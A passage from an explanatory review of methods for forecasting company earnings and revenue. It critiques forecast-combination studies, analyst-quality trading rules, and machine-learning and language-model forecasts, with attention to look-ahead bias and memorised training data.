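| Hit-rate or win-rate loss, average over five values of λ | 79.2% | 68.7% |
| Hit-rate or win-rate loss, no discounting | 83.2% | 71.9% |
| Bayesian model | 82.4% | 62.7% |
| Forecast equal to last quarter's revenue | 39.7% | 17.0% |
| Forecast equal to revenue a year earlier | 28.1% | 6.7% |

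In the squared-error and Bayesian rows, the hit rate and the win rate come from the same forecasts, so the difference between them is the share of cases in which the forecast moved away from the consensus in the right direction but more than twice as far as it should have. That share is nearly a fifth. The difference can't be read this way in the second and third rows, where the two rates come from separate models.

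### What simpler rules would have scored

The two simple rules in the table are weak benchmarks. One uses revenue from a year earlier, which for a growing company is almost always below the current consensus, so the rule nearly always predicts a miss. If it predicted a miss every quarter for these companies, then they missed the consensus in 28.1 percent of quarters, and always predicting a beat would have been right 71.9 percent of the time.

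This is an inference from the published hit rate, since van Eijk and Ghosh do not report how often the companies beat the consensus. The year-ago rule predicts a beat when analysts expect revenue to fall. If it predicted a beat in 10 percent of quarters and was right in 70 percent of those, the companies beat the consensus about 76 percent of the time. Both figures are above the ten-year average of 66 percent for revenue beats in the S&P 500. One possible reason is that the list of companies dates from the end of the period, as in Ban and Mansour's study.

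Some of the companies were also far more predictable than others. In van Eijk's *Forecast Combinations Using Asymmetric Loss Functions with Applications in Revenue Forecasting*, every method had a hit rate of 100 percent for Salesforce and KLA and at least 95.8 percent for Arista, while the rates for IBM and Oracle ranged from 37.5 to 62.5 percent. A rule that predicts each company's more common past outcome should therefore do better than always predicting a beat.

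The hit-rate model appears to be such a rule. It sets the log-odds of a beat equal to an intercept plus the weighted average of the log forecasts, without using the consensus. For a company with forecast revenue of $10,000 million, the log is 9.2. If the intercept is −7.9, the log-odds are 1.3 and the probability of a beat is 79 percent. If all the analysts then raise their forecasts by 5 percent, the probability rises only to 80 percent. The probability is almost entirely determined by the intercept, which depends on how often the company has recently beaten the consensus.

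The effect of discounting supports this reading. When λ is 1, the latest quarter outweighs the other 11 combined, so the model should predict a repeat of the last outcome. Suppose a company beats the consensus in 21 of 24 quarters and its three misses are far apart. Always predicting a beat is wrong three times, a hit rate of 87.5 percent. Predicting a repeat is wrong six times, at each miss and in the quarter after it, a hit rate of 75 percent. For Accenture, Analog Devices, Applied Materials and Microsoft, the published hit rates are exactly 87.5 percent without discounting and 75 percent with the heaviest discounting.

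The 83.2 percent hit rate is therefore a good estimate of how often an investor could be right by predicting each company's usual outcome and almost entirely ignoring the analysts' current forecasts. The methods that used those forecasts to predict beats scored slightly lower.

### The intercept and the weights

van Eijk and Ghosh publish one set of estimated weights, for the last Cisco forecast in their test. Ten analysts qualified. The Bayesian model gave each of them between 9.5 and 10.4 percent of the weight and added 0.8 percent to the result. The win-rate method also kept the weights fairly close to equal and added between 0.8 and 1.1 percent. For Cisco, both methods came close to taking a simple average and correcting it for the company's usual bias. The squared-error method gave all the weight to a single analyst unless it discounted old quarters heavily.

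The methods may have had little chance of producing anything other than near-equal weights, so these weights don't establish that the analysts were equally good. The win-rate search started from equal weights, and its loss function gives only weak guidance on how to adjust them.

The data seem to have had almost no effect on the Bayesian model's estimates of the weights. Its average estimate of λ was between 0.0982 and 0.0986 for all 23 companies, and the model's formulas still give an average of 0.098 if we set all the forecast errors to zero. The likely cause is a prior that was meant to be neutral. It enters the calculation of the error variance as 0.1, alongside half the average squared error. In logs, errors of 3 percent contribute only 0.00045, so the prior overwhelms them.

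This also weakens van Eijk and Ghosh's conclusion, based on the low estimates of λ, that old quarters deserve almost as much weight as recent ones. The win-rate results are better evidence for that conclusion, since the average win rate fell from 71.9 to 65.2 percent as λ rose from 0 to 1.

A simple benchmark for the win rates is to add one dollar to every consensus revenue forecast. The result would be closer to actual revenue than the consensus nearly every time a company beat the consensus, or about 72 percent of the time by the estimate above. The best win-rate model scored 71.9 percent. The study does not report average or squared errors, so it does not show how much closer to actual revenue the combined forecasts were.

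van Eijk and Ghosh instead compare their hit rates with the 66 percent reported by AKAnomics, a company that sells revenue forecasts. AKAnomics's researchers argue that nobody without special information should expect to do better than 50 percent. That would be true if beats and misses were equally common. Since they are not, hit rates from different sets of companies are not comparable unless we know how often each set beat the consensus.

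Van Eijk's thesis extends this work by modeling the most likely outcome instead of the average one. One version, which allows for lopsided errors, had higher hit and win rates than the earlier Bayesian model. We would expect this when a few large misses pull the average below the most likely outcome, but a forecast of the most likely outcome will usually have a larger squared error than a forecast of the average.

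### Why predicting a beat may earn nothing

Suppose a company beats the consensus 80 percent of the time, and investors know this. A beat raises the share price by 1 percent and a miss lowers it by 4 percent. Someone who predicts a beat and buys before every announcement is right 80 percent of the time, but the average return is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 4, or zero. Veenman and Verwijmeren point out that if investors fully allow for differences in the chance of a beat, whatever predicts beats should not predict returns around announcements. Their earlier result on past pessimism suggests that investors allow for these differences only partly.

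How we predict analysts' errors also matters. Swedroe's *When Analysts Get It Wrong* describes research that compared two measures of predicted bias. Sorting shares by the older measure produced a monthly return difference of −0.15 percent, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sorting by the newer one produced a return of 0.70 percent a month after 2000, adjusted for five common risk factors. Most of the shares with the highest predicted bias had already had bad news, such as falling prices and downward revisions. Shares that have done badly often continue to do so for some months. The standard five-factor adjustment doesn't account for this pattern, called momentum, so part of the return may have come from it.

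### Following the more accurate half of analysts

Michaely and colleagues tested whether investors could profit from knowing which analysts are more accurate. For companies with at least four analysts, they classified analysts as high-quality in a given year if their last forecasts of the previous year were in the more accurate half. They then compared the average forecast of these analysts with the consensus.

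| High-quality analysts covering the company | Reduction in average absolute error |
|---|---|
| 1 or more | −3.3% |
| 2 or more | −1.1% |
| 4 or more | 1.2% |
| 6 or more | 2.0% |
| 8 or more | 2.7% |
| 10 or more | 2.6% |

The high-quality average was less accurate than the consensus across the whole sample and more accurate only for companies with several high-quality analysts. Even with eight or more, the average error for a $50 share would fall only from 18.9 to 18.4 cents.

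An appendix to the paper derives when averaging only the high-quality analysts' forecasts is more accurate than averaging everyone's. If all errors are independent and half of the analysts are high-quality, the other half's error variance must be more than three times as large, which means errors more than about 73 percent larger. In the data, the less accurate half's errors the next year were only about 10 percent larger, so with independent errors, dropping those analysts would make the average worse. The threshold depends on the share of analysts who are high-quality, not on how many analysts cover the company.

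As with Butler and colleagues' weights, the gain for widely followed companies therefore probably comes from reducing errors that the less accurate analysts share, such as missing the same late news. If so, an average of recent forecasts might do as well as the high-quality average, without ranking the analysts.

### Returns around the announcement

Michaely and colleagues then based a trading rule on the difference. The rule was to buy a share before the annual announcement if the high-quality average was above the consensus, and to sell it short, which earns money when the price falls, if the average was below. They measured returns over the announcement day and the next trading day, adjusted for common risk factors. The table also shows a version that compares the high-quality average with the other analysts' average.

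| Comparison | All signals | Large signals only |
|---|---|---|
| High-quality average against the consensus | 0.14% | 0.20% |
| High-quality average against the other analysts' average | 0.19% | 0.24% |

Only the 0.19 percent return was significant at the 5 percent level. The ranks came from the previous year, so an investor could have known them in time. But the result depends on the measure of accuracy. When the researchers ranked analysts by their average error over the 300 days before the announcement, the return for the comparison with the consensus fell to 0.10 percent and was no longer significant. That test used only about a third of the data, so it could easily have missed a small effect. We would also expect the drop if part of the original return came from analysts who revise late.

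In the 2017 version of their paper, Michaely and colleagues concluded that investors fixate on the consensus. Among companies with at least four high-quality analysts, the share price moved by 0.75 percent for each surprise equal to 1 percent of the price when they measured the surprise against the consensus, and by 0.69 percent when they measured it against the high-quality analysts' average. They argue that investors who recognized the better forecasts should respond more to surprises measured against the high-quality average.

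However, an average of fewer forecasts contains more random noise, and noise in a measure of surprise lowers the estimated response to it. The smaller response could therefore appear even if investors weighted every analyst correctly. The response was even lower, at 0.60 percent, when the researchers measured the surprise against the average forecast of the less accurate analysts. They take this as a sign that investors recognize some of the difference in quality.

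### How much investors have already learned

A better forecast is worth less to a trader if other investors already know whose forecasts to trust. Chen, Francis and Jiang found that investors rely more on an analyst's record as it gets longer (see the section on shrinkage). They published estimates of the size of this adjustment.

The table shows how much a new forecast moves the share price when it differs from the consensus by 1 percent of that price. It compares an analyst at the edge of the most accurate tenth with one at the edge of the least accurate tenth.

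| Length of record | Accurate analyst | Inaccurate analyst |
|---|---|---|
| 2 past errors | 0.46% | 0.44% |
| 25 past errors | 0.56% | 0.46% |

When investors have seen only two of each analyst's forecast errors, they hardly distinguish between the analysts, but after 25, the accurate analyst's forecast moves the price by about 22 percent more. These figures come from a regression that Chen and colleagues fitted to forecasts from the 1990s, where an accurate record partly reflects how easy the company is to forecast. Still, the figures suggest that the share price includes some of the better analysts' information as soon as they publish it, well before the earnings announcement.

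This is easier to reconcile with the final version of Michaely and colleagues' study than with the earlier ones. The abstract of the 2019 version still describes investors as fixated on the consensus, with "significant negative economic implications". According to the version published in 2024, *Do Differences in Analyst Quality Matter for Investors Relying on Consensus Information?*, the better analysts' average forecast adds too little to matter, but the extent to which these analysts disagree with one another is useful.

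### Disagreement, volatility and drift after the announcement

In the 2017 version, greater disagreement among high-quality analysts before an annual announcement predicted a more volatile share price in the following month, but disagreement among the less accurate analysts did not. A plausible explanation is that the spread of forecasts is a better sign of real uncertainty when none of them are careless or out of date.

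Michaely and colleagues also linked disagreement to post-earnings-announcement drift, the tendency of a share price to keep moving in the direction of the earnings surprise for weeks or months. Investors following a standard drift strategy buy shares of companies that beat the consensus and sell short those that miss it. They tested this strategy separately on companies whose high-quality analysts disagreed more than their analysts as a whole, and on companies whose high-quality analysts disagreed less. The table gives the strategy's average monthly return, adjusted for risk factors.

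| Holding period | High-quality analysts disagreed more | High-quality analysts disagreed less |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.44% | −0.76% |
| 3 months | 2.46% | 0.01% |
| 5 months | 0.72% | 0.30% |
| 6 months | 1.58% | 0.17% |
| 11 months | 0.85% | 0.37% |

Over 11 months, this adds up to about 9.4 percent where high-quality analysts disagreed more and 4.1 percent where they disagreed less. The researchers conclude that the drift occurs mainly when high-quality analysts are uncertain. This may be because investors respond cautiously to a surprise when the outlook is unclear, and the price catches up as more information arrives.

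The estimates are imprecise, though. Where high-quality analysts disagreed more, the total return is 7.4 percent after three months, 3.6 percent after five and 9.5 percent after six. A real drift would build up more smoothly. The paper tests whether each return differs from zero, but not whether the two groups differ from each other. By 11 months, the group with less disagreement also has some drift, significant at the 10 percent level.

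The published version adds a strategy based on option straddles. A straddle combines an option to buy a share with an option to sell it at the same price, so it pays off after a large move in either direction. An investor who can predict volatility better than the options market should be able to profit from straddles. However, straddles have been profitable around earnings announcements even without such a prediction. Gao, Xing and Zhang (2018), in *Anticipating Uncertainty*, found that the average straddle bought three days before an announcement returned 3.34 percent by the announcement date. A strategy that uses analysts' disagreement has to return more than that to show that the disagreement adds anything.

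### Trading costs and publication

The two-day returns of 0.14 to 0.24 percent are before trading costs. Each is the return on the shares bought minus the return on the shares sold short, so it has to cover the cost of opening and closing both positions. The profit disappears if opening and closing each position costs between 0.07 and 0.12 percent, or 3.5 to 6 cents on a $50 share. These costs include the gap between buying and selling prices, the effect of the trade on the price, and the fee for borrowing shares to sell short. Michaely and colleagues argue that costs should be low because the high-quality average is most accurate for large companies with many analysts, but the returns still leave little room for them.

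Trading costs matter more for straddles than for the drift strategy, because the gap between buying and selling prices is usually much wider for options than for shares. The drift strategy needs only one round trip to earn its return over 11 months, and its main risk is that the estimate is wrong.

Publication may also reduce the returns. The data of Michaely and colleagues end in 2015, two years before the earliest version of their paper listed here. Once a rule is public, investors can buy ahead of the announcement, which raises the price early and leaves less profit for later buyers. Some may already have been doing this, since StarMine had long sold forecasts weighted by analysts' accuracy. A test on announcements since 2017 would show how much of the return is left. Publication is less likely to reduce accuracy, because a forecast can be just as close to the reported figure after everyone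 starts using it.

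## Combining analysts with statistical models and language models

Combining a statistical model's earnings forecast with analysts' forecasts can improve accuracy even if the model is less accurate than the analysts, as long as its errors differ from theirs. Analysts know things that are missing from a company's accounts, such as what managers have told them about current orders. A model applies the same rule to every company, and it can be trained on past results to identify how analysts tend to go wrong.

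### When a less accurate model helps

Suppose the consensus and a model are both unbiased, and their errors have standard deviations of 10 and 12.5 cents. The formula for two analysts in the section on weighting also gives the best weights here. The table shows how these weights depend on the correlation between the two errors.

| Correlation of errors | Weight on the model | Standard deviation of the combined error |
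|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 36% | 8.5¢ |
| 0.5 | 29% | 9.4¢ |
| 0.8 | 0% | 10.0¢ |

The less accurate forecast should get a positive weight whenever the correlation is below the ratio of the two standard deviations, which is 10/12.5, or 0.8, in this example.

De Silva and Thesmar's breakdown of forecast errors suggests that a model will usually pass this test, since only the analysts' error contains predictable error and noise. If the components are uncorrelated, the best weight is:

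weight on the model = (predictable error + noise) ÷ (predictable error + noise + information advantage)

For one-year forecasts, their estimates of the three terms were 2.4, 1.6 and 5.7 percent of squared EPS, so the model should get 4.0/9.7, or about 41 percent, of the weight. By this rough calculation, the combination's squared error would be about 15 percent lower than the analysts', even though the models were less accurate on their own.

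In *From Man vs. Machine to Man + Machine*, Cao, Jiang and colleagues (2021) found that people and models also complement each other in predicting share returns. Their AI analyst did better when information was plentiful and transparent, while human analysts did better for companies in financial distress or with many intangible assets, such as patents. Combining the two substantially reduced extreme errors.

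### Testing whether one forecast adds to another

A regression of past results on both forecasts shows whether the model adds anything:

reported EPS = a + b₁ × analysts' forecast + b₂ × model's forecast + unexplained part

If b₂ is zero, the analysts' forecast already contains everything useful in the model's forecast, and economists say that it "encompasses" the model. If b₁ and b₂ are both positive, each forecast contains something the other lacks. When the weights add up to one, we can write the same regression as a correction to the analysts' forecast:

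reported EPS − analysts' forecast = a + b₂ × (model's forecast − analysts' forecast) + unexplained part

If the analysts forecast $1.00, the model forecasts $1.10, b₂ is 0.3 and a is zero, the combined forecast is $1.03.

Harris and Wang, in *Model-Based Earnings Forecasts vs. Financial Analysts' Earnings Forecasts*, compared a statistical model with analysts for US companies from 1976 to 2015. Their model predicts EPS from current earnings, accruals, and the current and previous year's share price and book value (assets minus debts). They re-estimated it each year from the preceding ten years of data. Its one-year-ahead forecasts had an average absolute error of 6.0 percent of the share price, compared with 6.3 percent for the analysts and 6.8 percent for a no-change forecast.

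The regression gave a weight of 79.8 percent to the model and 30.7 percent to the analysts. The weights add up to more than 100 percent because the regression also corrects bias. At two years, the analysts' weight fell to 14.2 percent, and the rest went to this model and another based only on accounting data. The analysts' forecasts still added information at five years.

These weights probably understate how much analysts know. Harris and Wang scored every forecast against net income before extraordinary items, which the model was trained to predict, rather than the street earnings that analysts were forecasting. This mismatch may explain part of the analysts' very large average upward bias of 4.0 percent of the share price.

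The model may also have used newer information than the analysts. It used the share price three months after the fiscal year ended, while the analysts' forecasts came from the first month after the company announced its results. For a company that announces December results in late January, the consensus could date from February and the price from the end of March.

Even so, the analysts were more accurate than every model for the largest 60 percent of companies in one-year forecasts and the largest 30 percent in two-year forecasts. An investor who follows large companies should therefore give analysts more weight than the regression does.

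### Using daily and monthly data

Many older models receive new data about a company only when it publishes its accounts, whereas analysts can react to news at any time. *Automated Earnings Forecasts* (Ball and Ghysels, 2018) reduces this disadvantage with mixed data sampling (MIDAS), a regression method that predicts a quarterly figure from daily or monthly data.

A quarter has about 63 trading days. An ordinary regression of quarterly earnings on each day's share return would need 63 coefficients, far too many to estimate from a short record. Averaging the returns would need only one, but it would treat a return from last week like one from two months ago. MIDAS makes the weights follow a smooth curve, such as:

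weight on the return k days ago = e^(−θk) ÷ (sum of e^(−θj) over all days j in the quarter)

The only parameters left to estimate are θ, which sets how fast the weights decline, and one coefficient for the weighted return. If θ is 0.05, the latest day gets 5.1 percent of the weight and the earliest gets 0.2 percent. The forecast can change every day as new data arrive.

Alpha Architect's *Automated Earnings Forecasts* (2018), a summary of Ball and Ghysels's study, reports that they combined forecasts based on two measures of the company's share returns and six economic variables. For horizons of a quarter or less, the combined forecasts' errors were 36 percent smaller than those of a model based only on past earnings and 10 percent smaller than the analysts'.

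The model's advantage over analysts came mostly from smaller companies and companies whose analysts disagreed. Smaller companies usually have fewer analysts, so averaging their forecasts removes less noise. Disagreement can mean that some forecasts are out of date, which puts the consensus at a disadvantage against a model that updates daily.

Forecasts that combined the model's with the analysts' were systematically more accurate than the analysts' alone. Ball and Ghysels conclude that the model contains information the analysts' forecasts lack. Some of the gain may come from removing the analysts' average bias for the company, so a fair test would again compare the combination with an average of recent analyst forecasts corrected for that bias.

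### Card transactions and revenue

Investors also buy "alternative data", such as card transactions or satellite images of car parks, to estimate a company's sales before it reports them. Suppose a sample of cardholders spent $5 million at a retailer last quarter, and the retailer reported revenue of $500 million. The sample captured 1 percent of sales, so if its cardholders spend $5.2 million this quarter, we would estimate revenue of $520 million. But if the number of cardholders in the sample has also grown by 3 percent, the estimate should be only about $505 million.

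*Forecasting with Alternative Data* (Fleder and Shah, 2020) presents a model that estimates a company's revenue from very little data. The model assumes that each day's revenue, which is hidden, equals the previous day's revenue multiplied by a constant, plus noise, and that card spending is an unknown fraction of that revenue, plus noise. Reported quarterly revenue gives the sum of the daily figures, which lets the model estimate the fraction and the size of the noise. A version of the Kalman filter, a method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements, updates the revenue estimate as card data arrive.

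The researchers tested the model on 306 quarterly revenue figures from 34 companies. According to MIT News' *Model beats Wall Street analysts in forecasting business financials*, the companies were retailers, the data covered 2015 to 2018, and a hedge fund supplied the card transactions. The model was closer to reported revenue than the consensus in 175 quarters, or 57.2 percent. If the two were equally accurate and the quarters independent, a share at least this far from 50 percent would occur about 1 percent of the time.

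However, if these retailers beat the revenue consensus as often as S&P 500 companies do, about 66 percent of the time, adding one dollar to every consensus forecast would have won more often. *Bayesian Modal Regression for Forecast Combinations* (2025) notes that Fleder and Shah did not disclose which companies they used, so nobody can check how often these retailers beat the consensus.

The size of the errors is better evidence. The model's root mean squared error was 2.7, 16 percent lower than the consensus's 3.2, and adding a dollar could not produce that reduction. The median absolute error fell only from 1.3 to 1.2, so the model helped most by avoiding some of the consensus's large errors.

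But the test gave the model information that an investor would not have had. Fleder and Shah left out one quarter at a time and fitted the model to all the others, including later ones. A forecast for 2016 could therefore use the share of sales that card data captured in 2017 and 2018. The data covered only nine quarters per company on average. For a company with nine, the model could use eight other quarters to forecast the third, whereas an investor at the time would have had only two.

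Their figures for one company show how much the two sets of errors can differ. In one quarter the model was off by 3.0 percent and the consensus by 18.2 percent, while in another the model was off by 9.1 percent and the consensus by 1.5 percent. Card data could therefore be useful in a combination even for companies where forecasts based on them are no more accurate than analysts' forecasts.

Fleder and Shah proved that their model tracks revenue more accurately when companies report totals more often. They used this result to dispute General Motors' 2018 claim that monthly sales figures were not useful to investors. The result also implies that the SEC's proposal to allow semiannual reporting would make forecasts from card data less accurate, because the model would have fewer totals to learn from.

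### Machine learning that corrects analysts' forecasts

A model can also take the analysts' forecast as an input and learn when that forecast is likely to be wrong. *Man vs. Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2020) does this with a random forest that uses analysts' forecasts, past earnings, share prices and returns, 67 financial ratios and four economic indicators. The analysts' forecast was the most important input, followed by past earnings and the share price.

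The analysts' average error rose from about 3 cents a share for forecasts one quarter ahead to 38 cents for forecasts two years ahead. The random forest's average error was within 3 cents of zero at every horizon, and its mean squared error was smaller than the analysts'. The researchers then ranked companies by how far the analysts' forecast exceeded the model's. A strategy of buying shares of the companies with the least optimistic forecasts and selling short those with the most optimistic ones returned 1.54 percent a month, adjusted for five risk factors.

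van Binsbergen and colleagues stated that their method did not use information from the future. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa (2025), in *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited*, found that it did, and that removing this look-ahead bias eliminated the return. Linear models produced equally accurate forecasts and better trading profits, and other machine-learning methods did not restore the result. The original researchers posted a corrigendum in January 2025.

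Look-ahead bias can enter a test even when every input to a forecast was public at the time. Suppose we test a model that learns from analysts' past errors by having it forecast 2015 earnings as of June 2015. An analyst's December 2014 forecast of those earnings was public by then, but its error was not yet known, because the company would not report until early 2016. Including that error in the training data would give the model information about 2015 earnings that was not available in June. We therefore have to check when each outcome used for training became public, as well as each input.

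In *Interpretable Machine Learning for Earnings Forecasts*, a University of Cologne working paper, Hess, Simon and Weibels (2025) criticize another kind of leak. Researchers often choose a model's settings by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits the model to part of the data and tests it on the rest. If they assign company-years to the parts at random, the model can be fitted to data from 2012 and tested on data from 2010. Hess and colleagues instead used separate periods, in chronological order, to fit the model, choose its settings and test it.

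One study combined several machine-learning methods, including neural networks, and used every item in companies' financial statements. The combined forecasts were more accurate than those of the best traditional linear approach, by about 11 percent at one year and 6 percent at five years. These gains are over models based on accounting data, not over analysts.

The models of Zhang and colleagues also used analysts' forecasts, which may already contain most of what a complicated method can extract from the accounts. This could explain why their result seems to conflict with the advantage of machine learning over linear models. Hess and colleagues also found that a linear formula could reproduce 90 to 94 percent of the variation in their own one-year forecasts, so even those forecasts depended little on complicated patterns.

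Results also depend on how researchers set up the model. Campbell, Ham and colleagues (2026), in *Expectations Matter*, tested thousands of versions and found that 80 percent failed to beat analysts. According to Terry College of Business' *Can AI beat your analyst?*, there were 3,024 versions, and three choices determined how accurate they were:

- minimizing absolute errors instead of squared errors
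- choosing settings with tests that keep the data in chronological order
- predicting a correction to the analysts' forecast instead of predicting earnings from scratch

Choosing the best of 3,024 versions after seeing the results would exaggerate that version's advantage. But Campbell and colleagues found that the best choices stayed the same over time, which makes luck a less likely explanation.

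The most accurate version mainly used analysts' past errors, the level of earnings they forecast and the share price. A simple bias correction also uses past errors, so it might achieve a good part of the gain. The model's advantage was modest for large companies but remained substantial for small ones, and it has narrowed in recent years. Share prices already reflected most of the correction, though some of the adjustment took up to nine months.

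Predicting whether earnings will rise is easier than predicting their level. In *Predicting Future Earnings Changes Using Machine Learning and Detailed Financial Data*, Chen, Cho and colleagues were better than analysts at predicting the direction of earnings. Given one company whose earnings will rise and one whose earnings will fall, their models give the first a higher probability of a rise about 68 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. But Hess and colleagues point out that when the same researchers predicted the level of earnings, using a smaller set of inputs, their model did worse than a no-change forecast.

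### Language models reading company filings

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read the text of a company's report as well as its figures. Wang and colleagues tested 13 of them on quarterly filings by US companies, drawn from 45,964 filings between 2001 and 2024. The models received management's discussion of the results, rankings of the company's financial figures against those of other companies, and a summary of analysts' forecasts. They then forecast the next quarter's GAAP EPS in two ways:

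- a direct forecast, such as $1.08
- an adjustment to the consensus, such as +$0.03, which the researchers then added to it

The direct forecasts were close to the analysts' on average, but only 41.1 percent of them fell between the lowest and highest analyst forecasts. Asking for an adjustment raised this share to 59.5 percent. The best models' direct forecasts beat the median individual analyst in 40 to 43 percent of cases. With adjustments, the most successful model did so in 52.5 percent of cases, and no other model did so in more than 50 percent.

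The models did worse than this comparison suggests. They had the new filing, which came out after the analysts made their forecasts. Beating the median analyst is also easier than beating the consensus. In the earlier example of five analysts, the median absolute error was 3 cents, but the consensus was off by only 1 cent. The most relevant benchmark for an adjusted forecast is the unadjusted consensus.

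Wang and colleagues conclude that starting from the consensus made forecasts less accurate, based on a 10.8 increase in the average absolute error. If this figure is in dollars per share, it cannot describe a typical company. The instructions limited adjustments to $3 in either direction, so if the models stayed within that limit, the consensus itself must have been off by at least $7.80 on average, far too much for ordinary quarterly earnings. A few companies with extremely high EPS, or forecasts and results based on different numbers of shares, probably account for most of the average error.

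Comparisons with individual analysts are less sensitive to such extremes. Starting from the consensus did not significantly change how often the models beat the median analyst, but they beat the best analyst 7.4 percentage points less often. This is expected because the models' forecasts stay near the average, and the most accurate analyst's forecast is often some distance from it.

The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training, and were much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Unlike the models that Campbell and colleagues tested, they were not trained on past forecast errors. The study is therefore evidence against simply asking a small language model for an EPS forecast, but it provides little evidence about what a larger or specially trained model could add.

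### When a model remembers the answer

Language models are trained on text that may include news reports of the earnings we later ask them to forecast. Suppose a model's training data end in December 2024, and we give it a filing from August 2019 and ask for the next quarter's EPS. Its training data may include an article reporting that the company earned $1.31 per share that quarter. Telling the model to use only the filing, as Wang and colleagues did, does not remove this information from the model.

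Information about later events can improve a model's forecast even if the model has not memorized the exact figure. If it has learned that a pandemic began in early 2020, it may forecast low profits for an airline from a filing that mentions no such risk. An investor at the time could not have done this, so a historical test would overstate how well the model forecasts.

One partial remedy is to hide the company's identity. Wang and colleagues replaced names, ticker symbols, dates and years with placeholders and asked one model to rank companies by how their shares would react to the filing. The correlation between its rankings and actual returns fell slightly, from 0.076 to 0.072, while the correlation with the following day's returns fell more, from 0.039 to 0.028. They conclude that the model was not relying on names and dates to recall what happened.

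But they did this only for share returns, and a model is more likely to have memorized EPS, which news reports state directly. The remaining text and figures, such as a distinctive product or revenue total, could also still identify the company.

A stronger test uses only results announced after the model's training data end. Recent quarters may be unusually easy or hard to forecast, so we should compare the model with the consensus in both periods:

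effect of memory = model's advantage over the consensus before the cutoff − its advantage after the cutoff

If the model's errors were 20 percent smaller than the consensus errors before the cutoff but only 2 percent smaller afterward, memory would probably explain most of the earlier advantage. Researchers also have to keep the model unchanged and prevent it from searching the web. The test covers few quarters at first, and one economic shock can affect many companies, so even thousands of forecasts from a single quarter would be weak evidence.

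Leakage of reported earnings into the training data should have inflated the language models' measured accuracy, so it does not explain why they failed to consistently beat individual analysts in this study. Leakage is a much greater concern when a language model beats the consensus in a historical test.

### Models that copy analysts' opinions

A language model whose forecasts repeat those of analysts adds little to the analysts' average, however accurate the model is. If its forecast equals the consensus plus random noise, its best weight in the combined forecast is zero.

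In *Fin-Bias*, Hu and Zhao (2026) used 8,868 research reports to test whether language models copy analysts' investment ratings. They asked models to rate each company as bullish, neutral or bearish after reading the full report, the report without the sentence giving the analyst's rating, or the report with a false rating in that sentence. OpenAI's GPT-5 agreed with the analyst 87.4 percent of the time when the report omitted the rating and 94.6 percent when it included it. Most models showed a similar or larger increase, and false ratings also influenced them.

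Agreement is high without the rating partly because the analysts were optimistic. They rated 72 percent of the companies bullish, so a model that always answered "bullish" would agree with them 72 percent of the time. The model can also still read the analyst's arguments in the rest of the report. The increase in agreement after adding one sentence is better evidence of copying.

Copying the analysts did not make the models' ratings accurate. When Hu and Zhao compared ratings with later share returns, the analysts and the models that saw their ratings were right about 33 percent of the time. Always answering "neutral" would have been right 40 percent of the time. Removing strongly opinionated sentences from the reports improved the accuracy of some models by 2 to 4 percentage points.

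Ratings are different from earnings forecasts, but the result suggests a way to combine language models with analysts. We could have the language model forecast earnings from the filing without giving it the consensus, then use a regression on past results to set the weight on its forecast. This keeps the model's errors more independent of the analysts'. There is less reason to withhold the consensus from a model trained on past results, because it can learn how much weight to give it.

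*CAME* (2026) uses a language model for a narrower task, extracting evidence from a company's disclosures to forecast its next-quarter revenue. For each piece of evidence, the model records the exact passage, the part of the business it affects, whether it points to higher or lower revenue, and how strong and lasting the effect is likely to be. A person can check that each passage appears in the source. But the model's ratings of strength could still be influenced by later results in its training data, so this method also needs testing on quarters after the training cutoff.
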